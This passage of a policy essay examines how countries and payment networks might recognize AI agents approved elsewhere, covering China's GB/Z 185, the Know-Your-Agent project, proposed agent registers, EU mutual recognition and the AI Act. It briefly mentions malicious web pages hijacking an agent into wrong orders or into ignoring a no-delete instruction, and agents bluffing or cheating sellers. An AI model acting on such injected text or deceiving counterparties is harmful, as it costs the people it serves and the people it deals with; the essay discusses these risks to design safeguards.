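China is already promoting GB/Z 185 in other countries. According to the state television report, an English translation is public, Russian and Arabic versions will follow, and officials plan to work with the countries of Southeast Asia. SESEC thinks it highly likely that China will develop its agent protocols at home and then propose them to international standards bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies.

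On July 9, 2026, the ITU opened a possible route by announcing a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, which any interested expert can join (ITU, 2026). The group is meant to produce common definitions, reference architectures for identity and discovery, ways to make credentials work across systems, and security benchmarks for assessing agents continuously. It reports to Study Group 17, the ITU's expert group for security standards. The focus group does not itself make binding rules, and ITU standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law.

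The announcement does not mention the Chinese standard, and the group's agenda is compatible with either full harmonization or a minimal floor. A reference architecture for identity and discovery could closely resemble the first five parts of GB/Z 185, which would extend one country's standard to many others. Ways to make credentials work across systems would instead let China, Chile and the EU keep their own registers and recognize each other's agents. The group also plans to assess how agents behave, which the Chinese standard mostly does not cover.

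The group scheduled its first meeting for Paris in November 2026 and its second for Geneva in January 2027. It is unclear what the Paris meeting achieved. Timing may matter as much as the content, because the mandatory standards in China's June plan have deadlines of only 8 to 18 months. If the identity codes get a similar deadline soon after the pilots, they could become compulsory before the ITU has agreed on anything. Foreign companies would then already have adapted to the Chinese codes, and their governments would have less reason to insist on a different system.

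## Recognizing agents approved elsewhere: payment networks and proposed registers

Payment networks are working on how to treat an agent that somebody else has already approved, a question China's standard leaves open. On September 10, 2026, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International announced a joint project called Know-Your-Agent, named after the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out on their clients. Ant International runs Alipay+, which connects more than 50 digital wallets and banking apps to 150 million merchants. According to Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026), the companies will look for common principles, while each network keeps its "own verification and decisioning processes".

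The project aims to make every agent traceable to a verified person or business across all the networks. It also aims to hold agents to shared requirements on security and behavior, and to have the networks keep monitoring the transactions of agents they have approved.

Under a small interoperability floor plus a weak form of mutual recognition, Mastercard could treat Visa's approval of an agent as evidence in the agent's favor, but could still reject the agent.

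### What the existing protocols prove

Each company already has its own protocol. In Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an approved agent signs its request to a shop with a private cryptographic key. The shop rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, a valid signature shows that the request is unaltered and comes from a trustworthy source, which in practice means an agent Visa has approved. VentureBeat reports that the agent also indicates whether it is there to browse or buy, and whether its user already has an account with the shop.

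The signature doesn't prove that the agent will behave well. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of technologies and laws, points out that current methods authenticate the "container" of an agent's identity, such as a key or certificate, not the model or instructions that determine what it does. If a malicious web page tricks the hotel's agent into ordering the wrong dishwasher, the order still carries a valid signature.

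The joint announcement gives much less detail about the other two protocols. Mastercard's chief digital officer says that Verifiable Intent helps keep purchases "grounded in consent", so it is presumably meant to provide evidence of what the user agreed to. The announcement names Ant's Agentic Mobile Protocol without describing it. One protocol's proof can replace another's only if both establish the same fact. If Visa's protocol shows who sent an order and Mastercard's shows that the user wanted it, a shop may need both.

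The project also builds on SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), a framework that Singapore's central bank and financial regulator published with banks and technology firms in July 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes it as a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. The agent must declare what it proposes to do, and the bank checks that the action is authorized and assesses it before allowing it, and keeps records for later review. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that firms have tried SAFR on several tasks, including routine payments within preset limits.

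SAFR addresses the weakness that Otsuka and colleagues describe, because it examines each action and not just the agent's credentials. If the hotel had authorized 400 towels, the checkpoint should catch an order for 10,000. But SAFR is neither regulation nor official guidance, so a bank that ignores it breaks no rule. It also concerns checks within a single institution, so Know-Your-Agent would have to add rules on when one institution may rely on another's checks.

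### One agent, two networks

Suppose Visa has approved the hotel's agent, and the agent has paid a German shop for towels by card. The shop checked the agent's signature against Visa's registry, and the agent sent payment data, which Visa makes optional, with the order. The agent now tries to buy cleaning cloths from a Chinese seller that accepts payment only through a wallet in Ant's network.

No common protocol covers this second purchase. The table lists what Ant could accept from Visa and what somebody would have to check again, both inferred from the project's three aims.

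| Fact | Could Ant rely on Visa? |
|---|---|
| The hotel operates this agent | Yes, if Ant accepts the link that Visa verified |
| The agent meets the security and behavior requirements | Partly. The requirements would be shared, but Ant would make its own decision |
| This order comes from that agent, unaltered | No. Every order needs a fresh check |
| The hotel's manager authorized this purchase | No. Visa's approval covers the agent, not each thing it buys |
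| The wallet holds enough money | No |
| The payment is not fraudulent | No, although Visa's records of the agent's past conduct could help |
| Chinese law permits the sale | No. This is outside the project's aims |

Recognition would therefore mostly save work when a developer first connects an agent to a new network. Networks would still check each purchase, so Ant could stop a dangerous agent that Visa had approved by mistake.

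The second row is the hardest to interpret because the companies want fewer duplicate checks of agents' identities but also want each network to keep its own verification. Developers save little if Ant tests every agent from scratch against the shared requirements, but if Ant has to accept Visa's test results, it gives up that part of its own verification. The networks could compromise by accepting each other's results for small purchases and retesting for large ones, but they have not announced any such rule.

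The companies have announced very few rules. At launch, the project had no common specification, governing body or timetable, and the companies said only that they would "explore opportunities to work towards common principles". They did not explain who would bear the loss if an agent approved by one network misbehaved on another, or whether all three would have to drop an agent that one of them expelled. The part of the work that builds on SAFR covers payments in Singapore, so purchases between Chile and China may not be covered until later.

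Nine days later, *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) still described banks and card networks as "racing to verify who—or what—is spending money". It is unclear whether the three companies have published any common rules since then. Visa says that its first specifications apply only to its own network, but that it is also working with standards bodies, including the IETF, and with the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.

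### Registers that other countries could accept

Payment networks can decide among themselves whose agents to admit, but they cannot settle questions of liability for everyone else. Three papers from 2026 propose systems that would give governments a larger role.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) addresses the problem that agents are hard to count, since an agent can copy itself, start helpers that run on other companies' models and shut them down a minute later. The paper proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its owners' names would be on record, and a public register would hold the cryptographic keys that prove an action is the A-corp's.

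The agent in charge of an A-corp could give helper agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100. A seller would check the permission against the register, which should take a fraction of a second, and would not need to know how many agents were involved. This avoids a difficulty with China's identity codes, since short-lived helpers would not need codes of their own. The seller would not normally learn who owns the A-corp, just as a shop that accepts a credit card relies on the bank to know the customer.

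Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries could recognize each other's A-corps, as they already do with companies, if the A-corps meet minimum standards. This combines a floor with mutual recognition. The paper gives international banking rules as a model, but it covers the subject in only one paragraph and does not list the standards.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which an agent remains an object that the law attaches to somebody. An independent register would link each agent to one or more identified people or companies, and the paper considers how to build it on existing digital identity systems. Each agent would also carry its legal mandate in a form that software can evaluate before the agent acts. A clause in the mandate could incorporate the legislation and court decisions that apply to that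 act at that moment.

This clause could let the hotel's agent follow German rules when it buys towels and Chinese rules when it buys cloths, without anyone having to make the two sets of rules uniform. But somebody would have to turn each country's law into a form the software can use, keep it up to date and decide which country's law governs the purchase. Blycha and colleagues list the register's governance, its basis in legislation and empirical testing among their open questions.

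*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that countries share only a vocabulary. Developers would publish a standard machine-readable file for each AI system, listing its purpose, training data, bias, energy use and limitations. Each country would apply its own thresholds to the same figures. In the paper's example, a medical system that scores 0.87 on a measure of whether it treats groups alike would be accepted in a country that requires 0.80 but rejected in one that requires 0.90.

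The proposal covers AI systems in general, and bias and energy figures say little about how an agent shops. A version for the hotel's agent might include entries like these:

```
"log_retention_months": 6,
"human_approval_above_usd": 500,
"discloses_ai_status": true
```

German software that requires logs to be kept for 24 months could reject this agent immediately, and the developer would learn why without hiring a German lawyer. A shared vocabulary makes differences between rules easier to discover but does not remove them.

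The format could spread without a treaty. Wasi and colleagues point to standard lists of software components, which became common after the US government began to require them from its suppliers. They acknowledge the worry that standards fall behind the technology or favor large firms. In response, they propose changing the core of the format only every few years and letting countries or industries add modules in between. They also argue that having to follow several incompatible sets of rules already hurts small firms more than large ones.

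### Who pays when a recognized agent misbehaves

Under Know-Your-Agent, a harmed seller should be able to find out who operates an agent. That helps only if the seller can then recover its money.

With an A-corp, the seller would have a claim on the A-corp's assets. If the hotel put $5,000 into its A-corp and the agent's mistaken orders cost sellers $50,000, the sellers would recover 10 cents on the dollar under the limited liability that Arbel and colleagues favor, because owners normally lose only what they invested. Courts could make the hotel itself pay if it gave the A-corp far too little money, mixed the A-corp's funds with its own or ordered the wrongful act. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly as a reward for registering, and accept that countries may need to abandon it if too many victims go unpaid.

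Sellers can refuse to deal with an A-corp that has little money, but a pedestrian hit by a vehicle that an AI agent drives has no such choice. Arbel and colleagues therefore think that registration should eventually be compulsory for agents that deal with the public, and that businesses should have to check it. Recognition between countries makes the problem harder. If Chile lets A-corps operate with almost no capital and Germany has to recognize them, German victims bear some of the resulting losses. Minimum standards would need to cover capital or insurance to prevent this.

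Blycha and colleagues link every agent to someone who can be held responsible, but leave open whether that person should pay even when not at fault. They warn that such strict liability would discourage people from using agents unless there is a practical way to manage and insure the risk. Wasi and colleagues leave liability to local law.

Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents in April 2026, though courts can still apply general law. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Suing a foreign company over its agent is likely to be slower and less predictable than suing a domestic one, and none of the registers would change which court hears the case or whether another country enforces the judgment.

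### Withdrawing recognition

If the hotel's agent starts cheating sellers under the A-corp system, whoever controls the A-corp's main key can cancel the agent's permission. This is quick but depends on the owner or on another AI agent. Courts can also seize the A-corp's assets or dissolve it, which takes time but doesn't need the cooperation of either. A German court presumably could not dissolve a Chilean A-corp, though Germany could stop recognizing it.

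Blycha and colleagues call revocation in AULA a "legal kill switch" because it ends the agent's authority to act, although the program itself may keep running, as with China's identity codes. In the system that Wasi and colleagues propose, a certificate could lapse when monitoring shows that the AI's behavior has changed since certification. That would catch gradual changes that no single incident reveals, but somebody would have to collect the data in every country where the agent works.

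Revocation is harder when agents share a credential, because canceling it also shuts out the honest ones. A gateway that uses one code for all its agents has the same problem. Otsuka and colleagues report a survey in which only 21.9% of organizations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran agents on shared keys.

Another gap appears when agents delegate. If the hotel's agent hires a freight agent that hires a customs agent, no standard ready for everyday use lets each company trace the chain back to the hotel, according to the same survey. A foreign regime could stop recognizing the hotel's agent while the customs agent kept working for the hotel.

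### Shopping for the easiest approval

Mutual recognition gives developers a reason to apply wherever approval is easiest. Company registers show how this can happen. Arbel and colleagues note that many US states let people form companies without disclosing who owns them. An A-corp register would require disclosure, but one country could check owners' identities carefully while another accepted whatever applicants wrote.

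The danger exists even if no approver is especially lax. Suppose each approver mistakenly passes a dangerous agent 5% of the time, and the developer can try as many approvers as it likes. If 20 countries recognize each other's approvals, the chance that at least one of them lets the agent in everywhere is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

(As with chains of bridges, this assumes independent mistakes. If the approvers all use similar tests, the figure is much lower.)

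Countries should ideally share refusals as well as approvals, so that a second country could ask why the first refused an agent. The payment networks already have some protection because each can still reject an agent that another has approved. A dangerous agent would then have to pass every network's own check, but so would every honest agent, and the companies want to reduce this duplication.

Local thresholds give Wasi and colleagues' proposal a similar defense, because a developer gains nothing by choosing a country with low standards if the buyer's country applies its own. The developer could still choose a lenient auditor or run its tests on unusually easy data. The paper distinguishes between integrity and truthfulness, because a signature proves that nobody has altered the figures since, but not that they were right to begin with. It proposes letting independent auditors repeat the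 tests on the same data and spot-check the running system, which would make cheating riskier if someone pays for the audits.

AULA's link to digital identity might limit the choice of register somewhat, because most people have only one or two national identities, although a company can set up a subsidiary almost anywhere. Arbel and colleagues rely on minimum standards, which would work only if other countries could inspect a register and suspend their recognition of it. A country that earns fees from registrations has little reason to report its own failures.

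### Disagreement about what identity is for

All of these proposals assume that countries want roughly the same things from an agent's identity. Otsuka and colleagues doubt this. Their survey compared the rules in five jurisdictions:

| Jurisdiction | Main measures | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Duties to mark AI content and inform users; digital identity wallets designed for citizens | People should know when they are dealing with AI |
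| United States | No federal law on AI identity; technical work at NIST | Secure authentication and authorization |
| China | Labels on AI content; registration of public AI services | Tracing output to the system that produced it |
| Japan | Voluntary guidelines and disclosure | Accountability without binding duties |
| Singapore | A governance framework for agents; security advice on registers and short-lived credentials | Impersonation and unauthorized delegation |

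The paper concludes that harmonization will not remove the fragmentation, because the jurisdictions disagree about "what problem AI identity regulation is meant to solve". The comparison supports the claim that their priorities differ, but it is weaker evidence that their rules conflict. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent following the EU's transparency rules may break China's labeling rules, but both sets of rules call for machine-readable marks, and a developer could probably attach both. The survey also came out a month before China's standard on connecting agents, which addresses agents' identities much more directly than the labeling rules do.

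Equivalence decisions are hardest when the rules being compared have different purposes. The EU would have to say what people should be protected from before it could find that Chinese registration protects them as well as a European disclosure rule does. Registration helps an investigator find the company behind an agent, while disclosure lets a sales clerk know that the buyer is an AI, so neither can replace the other, however well it works.

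Countries that disagree about the purpose of identity rules may find it easier to agree on a list of facts they will accept from each other than to approve each other's agents outright. If a Chilean register has verified that the hotel owns an agent, a German seller worried about unpaid bills and a Singaporean bank worried about impersonation can both use that finding, and each can add its own requirements on disclosure or delegation.

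## The European Union: from detailed product rules to the AI Act

Since the 1960s, the countries that now form the European Union have had to decide when to accept one another's products. They tried one detailed law for everybody, then mutual recognition, then common goals with optional technical standards, and they still use all three. The AI Act follows the third approach and is the closest thing to a binding, comprehensive code that covers AI agents.

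### Waiting for a common rule on alcohol

At first, the member states tried to write a common law for each kind of product, often down to its dimensions and ingredients. The founding treaty required unanimity for most of these laws. Even where it allowed majority votes, governments respected one another's vetoes after a political deal in 1966. New technology also kept adding subjects that needed common rules.

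Alcohol shows how long this could take. The European Commission, which drafts the laws, proposed common rules for alcoholic drinks on December 7, 1976. The governments had still not approved them in February 1979, according to the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *Rewe-Zentral AG v Bundesmonopolverwaltung für Branntwein* (1979). The governments adopted common rules for spirits in 1989.

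### Cassis de Dijon

The Cassis de Dijon judgment offered a way to trade without waiting for common rules. Rewe-Zentral, an importer in Cologne, wanted to sell Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15–20% alcohol, but German law required fruit liqueurs to have at least 25%. Germany argued that because the law treated German and French drinks alike, it could keep the law until the member states agreed on a common one.

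Germany also argued that weak drinks get people used to alcohol more easily than strong ones, and that because alcohol is heavily taxed, a producer who uses less of it can undercut competitors. The Court replied that German shops already sold plenty of weak drinks and that people dilute many of the strong ones. It said a label showing the alcohol content would be enough to protect buyers. It ruled that if producers lawfully make and sell a drink in one member state, the others need a valid reason to keep it out. Valid reasons include effective tax supervision, public health, fair trading and consumer protection, but the national rule has to be necessary for that purpose.

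Germany had warned that a single country could then legislate for everyone, "without the collaboration or even the knowledge of the other Member States". Developers who register their agents wherever the requirements are easiest would exploit the same weakness. The judgment limits the danger, since the laxer foreign rule prevails only if the importing country cannot justify its own. But somebody has to judge each justification. The member states had a court that could overrule them, while no court has comparable power over Germany, China and Chile.

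The Court's preference for labels works less well for agents. Suppose a French hotel's agent keeps logs for six months and Germany requires 24. If the agent discloses this, a German seller can decide whether to take the risk, just as a drinker can decide whether to buy a weak liqueur. But disclosure gives no such choice to a neighbor who falls ill from the hotel's cleaning chemicals and needs the log a year later.

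### What happened when companies relied on it

The European Commission's *REFIT Evaluation* (2017) examined how mutual recognition worked for products without full common rules, which made up about 18% of the value of exports between member states. In a 2016 public consultation, 94.5% of companies said they check the destination's rules before entering a market, and 86% said they adapt the product if those rules would keep it out. Mutual recognition is supposed to make most of this checking and adapting unnecessary.

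According to the evaluation, 68% of respondents had tried to use mutual recognition, and authorities had refused half of them. But in its chart, 53% of respondents said they had been refused, 15% said they had not, and 32% did not answer, the same share that had never tried. If these are the same people, authorities refused 53 of every 68 who tried, or 78%. Neither figure reliably measures how often authorities wrongly refuse, because some refusals may have been justified and companies with a grievance are more likely to answer a consultation. In a separate Danish study, 24 of 35 companies also reported problems.

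Only about half of national authorities check whether a foreign product is already lawfully on sale in its home country. The European Commission gives 46% in one place and 53% in another. Some officials did not know about mutual recognition or were unsure what counts as lawfully on sale. Others felt safer with their own rules, whose background they understood. Officials who asked colleagues abroad had trouble finding the responsible office and sometimes got late or unclear answers.

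Companies had their own reasons for not relying on it. Fifteen percent of respondents had never used it because they did not know about it, and 4% because they did not trust it. Challenging a refusal is slow and expensive, so many companies adapt the product or give up on the market. Some design a single version from the start that meets every country's rules.

That strategy fails if the rules conflict. The UK, then a member, required flame-resistant chemicals in upholstered furniture, while other countries restricted the same chemicals to protect the environment. One manufacturer had to keep a second stock, which tied up about €150,000. It also spent about €50,000 extra on each type of product and cut its British range by a quarter. Mutual recognition could have removed the conflict only if the UK had given up its fire protection for imported furniture or the other countries had given up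 their environmental protection for it.

In the earlier log-retention example, local rules produced a loss of 0.5 and a uniform rule a loss of 1. If authorities wrongly refused half of all foreign agents, and each refusal did as much harm as a misread interaction, the loss under local rules would be 1.7, and the uniform rule would be clearly better.

### A form and a free appeal

The EU tried to repair mutual recognition with Regulation 2019/515, which has applied since April 2020. According to EUR-Lex's *Mutual recognition of goods*, a company can now use a voluntary declaration to show that its product is lawfully on sale in another member state. An authority that still wants to keep the product out must explain which public interest is at stake and why a milder measure would not be enough. The company can usually keep selling in the meantime.

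If the two sides disagree, the company can turn to SOLVIT, a network of national offices that resolve disputes over EU rights for free. SOLVIT's *Special procedure in the legal area of mutual recognition for goods* describes these offices as "arbitrators" under the regulation. The offices can ask the Commission for an opinion, but the opinion does not bind the authority.

Both ideas would suit agents. With a standard declaration, an official in Berlin could understand what a Chilean or French approval means, and a quick appeal would help a small developer who can't afford a lawsuit. But the regulation covers only goods, so it would not apply to an agent offered as an online service.

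Recent reports give little sign of a breakthrough. In *Free movement of goods* (2025), BusinessEurope, the main European employers' lobby, still asks for more guidance on mutual recognition and better enforcement, and complains that the problems it has raised for years "have gone largely unaddressed or worse". Member states must notify the European Commission of many planned rules. Between 2022 and 2024, about 15% of these notifications raised concerns about new barriers, according to the Commission's *The Single Market* (2025).

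Trade in goods between member states fell from 23.5% of the EU's GDP in 2023 to 22.0% in 2024. *The 2026 Annual Single Market and Competitiveness Report* (European Commission, 2026) attributes much of the recent fluctuation to energy prices. The figure also includes goods with common rules, so it provides little evidence about the effects of the regulation.

Recognition has worked better for professional qualifications. In 2023, member states accepted 82.2% of requests to recognize them, according to the same report. For doctors, nurses and a few other professions, recognition is automatic because the member states first agreed on minimum training. This combination of a floor and mutual recognition resembles the proposals for agent registers, and it suggests that officials trust foreign approvals more readily when they know what the approval guarantees. The combination also required a lot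 of common rule-making, and the member states have extended automatic recognition to very few professions.

### Goals in law, details in standards

In 1985, the member states adopted a third design, which they called the New Approach. A law under this approach sets only essential requirements, for example that a dishwasher must not give its user an electric shock. European standards bodies then write the technical details, such as how to test the insulation. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" can be rebutted. A manufacturer may also ignore the standard and prove safety in another way.

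A reform that took effect in 1987 also let governments adopt most single-market laws by majority vote, so it is hard to say how much of the faster progress afterward came from shorter laws.

The New Approach fully harmonizes the goals but leaves the means open. Germany cannot set stricter dishwasher safety rules for the risks that the EU law covers, but an engineer can introduce a new kind of insulation without waiting for an amendment. This resembles the advice from the robots.txt dispute to write rules about purposes rather than techniques. The revised version of the New Approach, called the New Legislative Framework, now underlies 29 laws and covers about 80% of industrial production, according to the European Commission.

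Its weak point is the supply of standards. Drafting one took 4.0 years on average in 2024, up from 3.2 the year before. Drone makers have had to meet EU requirements since 2023, but by May 2025 the standards bodies had completed only one of the eight standards needed. One company had to pay for a more expensive conformity assessment as a result. Standards may be voluntary in law, but small firms in particular find it hard to do without them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the Commission plans a "European product act" to revise the standardization system, the framework and the rules on checking products.

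### How far the AI Act is one code

The AI Act applies the same design to AI. It bans a few practices, sets detailed requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, and requires disclosure for some others. It applies directly in every member state, and according to its first recital, those states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly allows it.

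That is close to full harmonization, but the Act leaves several matters to member states:

- They may keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI.
- They may restrict remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, more tightly than the Act does.
- They choose the authorities that enforce the Act and set the penalties, within common maximums.
- They may set a different period for keeping the logs of high-risk systems, which is otherwise at least six months.
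- Military, defense and national security uses are outside the Act altogether.

The fourth item means that even Europe's comprehensive code does not guarantee a single log period for the hotel's agent.

It is less clear what countries may do about systems that are not high-risk. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that the proposed Act covered nearly all AI systems but imposed duties on only a few. They warned that courts might interpret this as a decision to leave the others unregulated, which would stop countries from adding their own rules. If Germany required every shopping agent to keep logs for 24 months, the Court of Justice would probably have to decide whether the Act already settles the matter and therefore invalidates the German rule.

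### One agent, two jobs

The Act classifies a system by what people use it for. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) sorted common agents into nine categories and found that the same technology can fall under very different rules. An agent that summarizes meeting notes is subject only to disclosure duties, while one that screens job applications is high-risk and needs a conformity assessment.

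The hotel's agent is not high-risk when it buys towels. If the hotel were in Germany and also used the agent to rank applicants for a cleaning job, the high-risk duties would apply to that use once they take effect. The table shows how the Act applies to the eight norms for both uses.

| Norm | Buying towels | Ranking job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Say that it is an AI | Yes, to people, unless obvious | Yes, and applicants must also learn that a high-risk system is involved |
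| 2. Prove identity and principal | No rule | The developer must put its name on the system and register it. The agent need not prove its principal in each dealing |
| 3. Obey an authenticated stop order | No rule | A human overseer must be able to halt it. There is no common stop message for outsiders |
| 4. Respect a site's refusal of access | No rule for the agent | No rule for the agent |
| 5. Do not bluff | Only serious, harmful manipulation of people is banned | Same |
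| 6. Keep logs | No rule | At least 6 months, unless other law sets a different period |
| 7. Ask a human above a spending limit | No rule | Human oversight in proportion to the risk, but no fixed amount |
| 8. Refuse banned goods | Left to other laws | Left to other laws |

Although the AI Act is a comprehensive law, it requires a shopping agent to follow only one of the eight norms in full. This may be reasonable, since the legislators saw more danger in an unfair job rejection than in a bad order for towels, and contract, fraud and product laws already apply to the order. But the Act contains few common rules for dealings between strangers' agents.

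The fifth row could become more important. Nannini and colleagues report that the Commission's AI Office has called the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities "particularly relevant" for agents. But an invented rival offer that costs a hotel €400 would probably still be too minor, because the bans require significant harm. They also protect people, so a lie that only another agent reads may not count.

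The high-risk duties are also more demanding for an agent than for a chatbot. A malicious web page may cause an agent's model to ignore an instruction not to delete files, so the instruction does not count as a security control. Nannini and colleagues conclude that developers have to enforce such limits outside the model. For example, an agent that only summarizes email should have no technical means of sending it. A human may have to approve each irreversible action beforehand if the remaining risk would otherwise be too high.

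A developer outside the EU can have its system assessed in its own country only if the EU has an agreement with that country. Even then, the foreign body checks the system against EU requirements. A Chilean certificate based on Chilean norms therefore has no legal effect under the Act, however strict those norms are.

### No definition of an agent

Neither the Act nor the draft standards define an AI agent. According to Nannini and colleagues, the legislators regulated AI systems in general so that they would not have to update the law for every new design. The Act still covers agents because they fit its broad definition of an AI system. There is no agreed international definition of an agent either, and developers who work in several countries find that terms such as "autonomous agent" and "agentic system" mean different things in each.

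A definition would have costs too. Developers could design around it, as the dispute over which page fetchers count as robots shows. The present approach has a different cost, which is that agents get rules written for products that stay the same after sale and do one job. Nannini and colleagues identify several places where this causes trouble:

The developer of a general-purpose agent often can't know whether a customer will use it to buy towels or to rank job applicants. The developer can forbid high-risk uses in the contract and block them technically, or build the agent to the strictest standard any foreseeable use might require. The second option is safer legally, but small customers pay for safeguards they don't use.

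Under the Act, a substantial modification can require a new conformity assessment. But an agent may change gradually as it accumulates memories and gains new tools, with no clear point at which it becomes a different product. The paper concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace.

If one agent delegates to several others, an impact assessment of the first may overlook the people the others affect. The published international standard on impact assessment has no method for assessing such chains. Securing each agent separately also doesn't prevent a harmful instruction from spreading between them.

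The AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026 and described its views on them as "only preliminary". A minimal floor could leave these questions open, but a comprehensive code must settle them or leave developers guessing.

### A law that had to wait for its standards

The Commission first asked the European standards bodies for AI standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. More than 1,000 experts have contributed. By early 2026, one of the seven main standards, on quality management, had been through public consultation, and the other six were still confidential working drafts. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft on risk management alone had more than 400 requests for reconsideration. The standards bodies decided to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a positive vote, without a further round, and aimed to finish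 by the end of 2026.

These standards are difficult partly because they have to protect fundamental rights, which no earlier product law under the framework had required. Engineers know how to test insulation, but it is much harder to agree on a test for whether an agent treats job applicants fairly. The standards also depend on one another, so a company that follows only the finished one gains little.

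International standards don't solve the problem. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known one for managing AI, deals mostly with risks to the organization that uses it, whereas the Act covers risks to other people. Following the standard brings no presumption of conformity with the Act. A developer trying to meet both the international and the European security standards has to work out the overlap itself, because nobody has published an official comparison.

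Without standards, companies would have had to meet the high-risk duties from August 2026 with little to go on. The EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the deadline. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026):

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date | Delay |
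|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

The delay spares companies from guessing how to comply, though those that prepared early benefited less from the money they spent. But a member state worried about agents that assess people's credit may have to wait until December 2027 for the Act's rules on them, because the Act probably prevents it from adding its own AI rules in the meantime. Data protection and consumer law still apply. Under a minimum floor, the member state could add its own AI rules without waiting.

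### What compliance might cost

The published estimates for the AI Act date mostly from 2021, before the law was final and before anyone sold agents widely. They differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about which companies would have to start from nothing.

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that an average high-risk system costs about €170,000 to develop. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000–7,000 and verification another €3,000–7,500, or about 5–9% of the development cost in total. These figures exclude the cost of building a quality management system, which the Act also requires. In the supporting study for the Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that cost at €193,000–330,000 for a company that has no such system, plus about €71,400 a year for upkeep.

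Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, estimated a far higher total in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). He put the cost at €31 billion over five years for the European economy, and at up to €400,000 for a smaller company with a turnover of €10 million that deploys one high-risk system. The €400,000 is almost exactly the top estimate for setting up a new quality management system and maintaining it for one year.

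Moritz Laurer, Andrea Renda and Timothy Yeung, who had worked on the supporting study, objected in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They argued that Mueller had applied their maximum overhead of 17% to all spending on AI, although they expected only 5–15% of systems to be high-risk. Also, the 17% was meant for companies that were not already doing any of the required work.

This is a convincing objection to the €31 billion figure, but less so to the €400,000 one. A young company building its first hiring agent may well have no quality management system, and it has few other products to spread the cost over. Agents could also cost more than any of these estimates if frequent changes lead to repeated assessments. The hotel's towel-buying agent would avoid nearly all of these costs because it is not high-risk.

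### One code or 27

The usual reply to complaints about cost is that a single European rule is cheaper than 27 national ones. The European Commission proposes "1 in, 27 out" as the guiding principle of the single market. How much a company gains depends on how many countries it sells in. If the common code costs €14,500 per system, the top of the Commission's range, and each simpler national code would cost €5,000, a developer that sells in three countries would save €500 with the common code. One that sells in all 27 would save €120,500, while one that sells only at home would pay €9,500 more.

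Many small companies are in the last group. The European Commission reports that only a quarter of small and medium-sized firms in the EU exported goods or services to other member states in 2024. Its 2025 strategy gives 3.6% for exports of goods alone. Some of the others might start exporting once a common code made it easier, and customers could benefit from foreign competition. But the savings go mostly to firms that already trade across borders, which tend to be larger.

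The comparison also assumes that all 27 countries would otherwise have written their own codes, but some might have written none or copied a neighbor's. Nannini and colleagues count eight sets of EU rules besides the AI Act that an agent's developer may have to follow, depending on what the agent does, including those on data protection, cybersecurity, online platforms and product liability. Even if each set is uniform across Europe, the developer still has to reconcile them.

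Even under a common law, procedures can vary by country. EU law requires producers to help pay for recycling their products, but member states run the schemes. The European Commission found that a company selling lighting equipment in three large member states needs 16 registrations with 10 authorities. Compliance with the AI Act could become similarly fragmented if national authorities interpret it differently or ask for different documents.

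The Commission has proposed another arrangement for company law, which it calls a 28th regime. It would add an optional set of European rules alongside the 27 national ones, and a business could choose the European rules when it wants to expand. If AI agents were treated the same way, a developer that exports could follow the European rules and sell in every member state, while one with only local customers could keep following its national rules. That would remove the extra €9,500 in the example. However, authorities and sellers would have to understand both sets of rules, and if the European rules were laxer than a country's own, developers there could choose them just to avoid the national ones.

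## Data protection: one code inside Europe, recognition outside it

The EU uses both designs for personal data. Inside the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been a single code since May 2018. For data sent abroad, the European Commission decides country by country whether the foreign rules protect people well enough. A finding that they do is called an adequacy decision, and it is an equivalence decision in the sense used here. The Commission has made three for the United States, and the EU's highest court has struck down two of them.

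Suppose a travel agency in Berlin uses an AI agent to book rooms, including rooms at the hotel in Chile. The agent handles customers' names, passport numbers and food allergies. It runs on a language model in an American data center, so these details may cross the Atlantic every time the agent chooses its next step.

### One code, with exceptions

The GDPR replaced laws that the member states had written under a 1995 directive. It binds companies directly, including foreign ones that offer goods or services to people in the EU. Fines for serious violations can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

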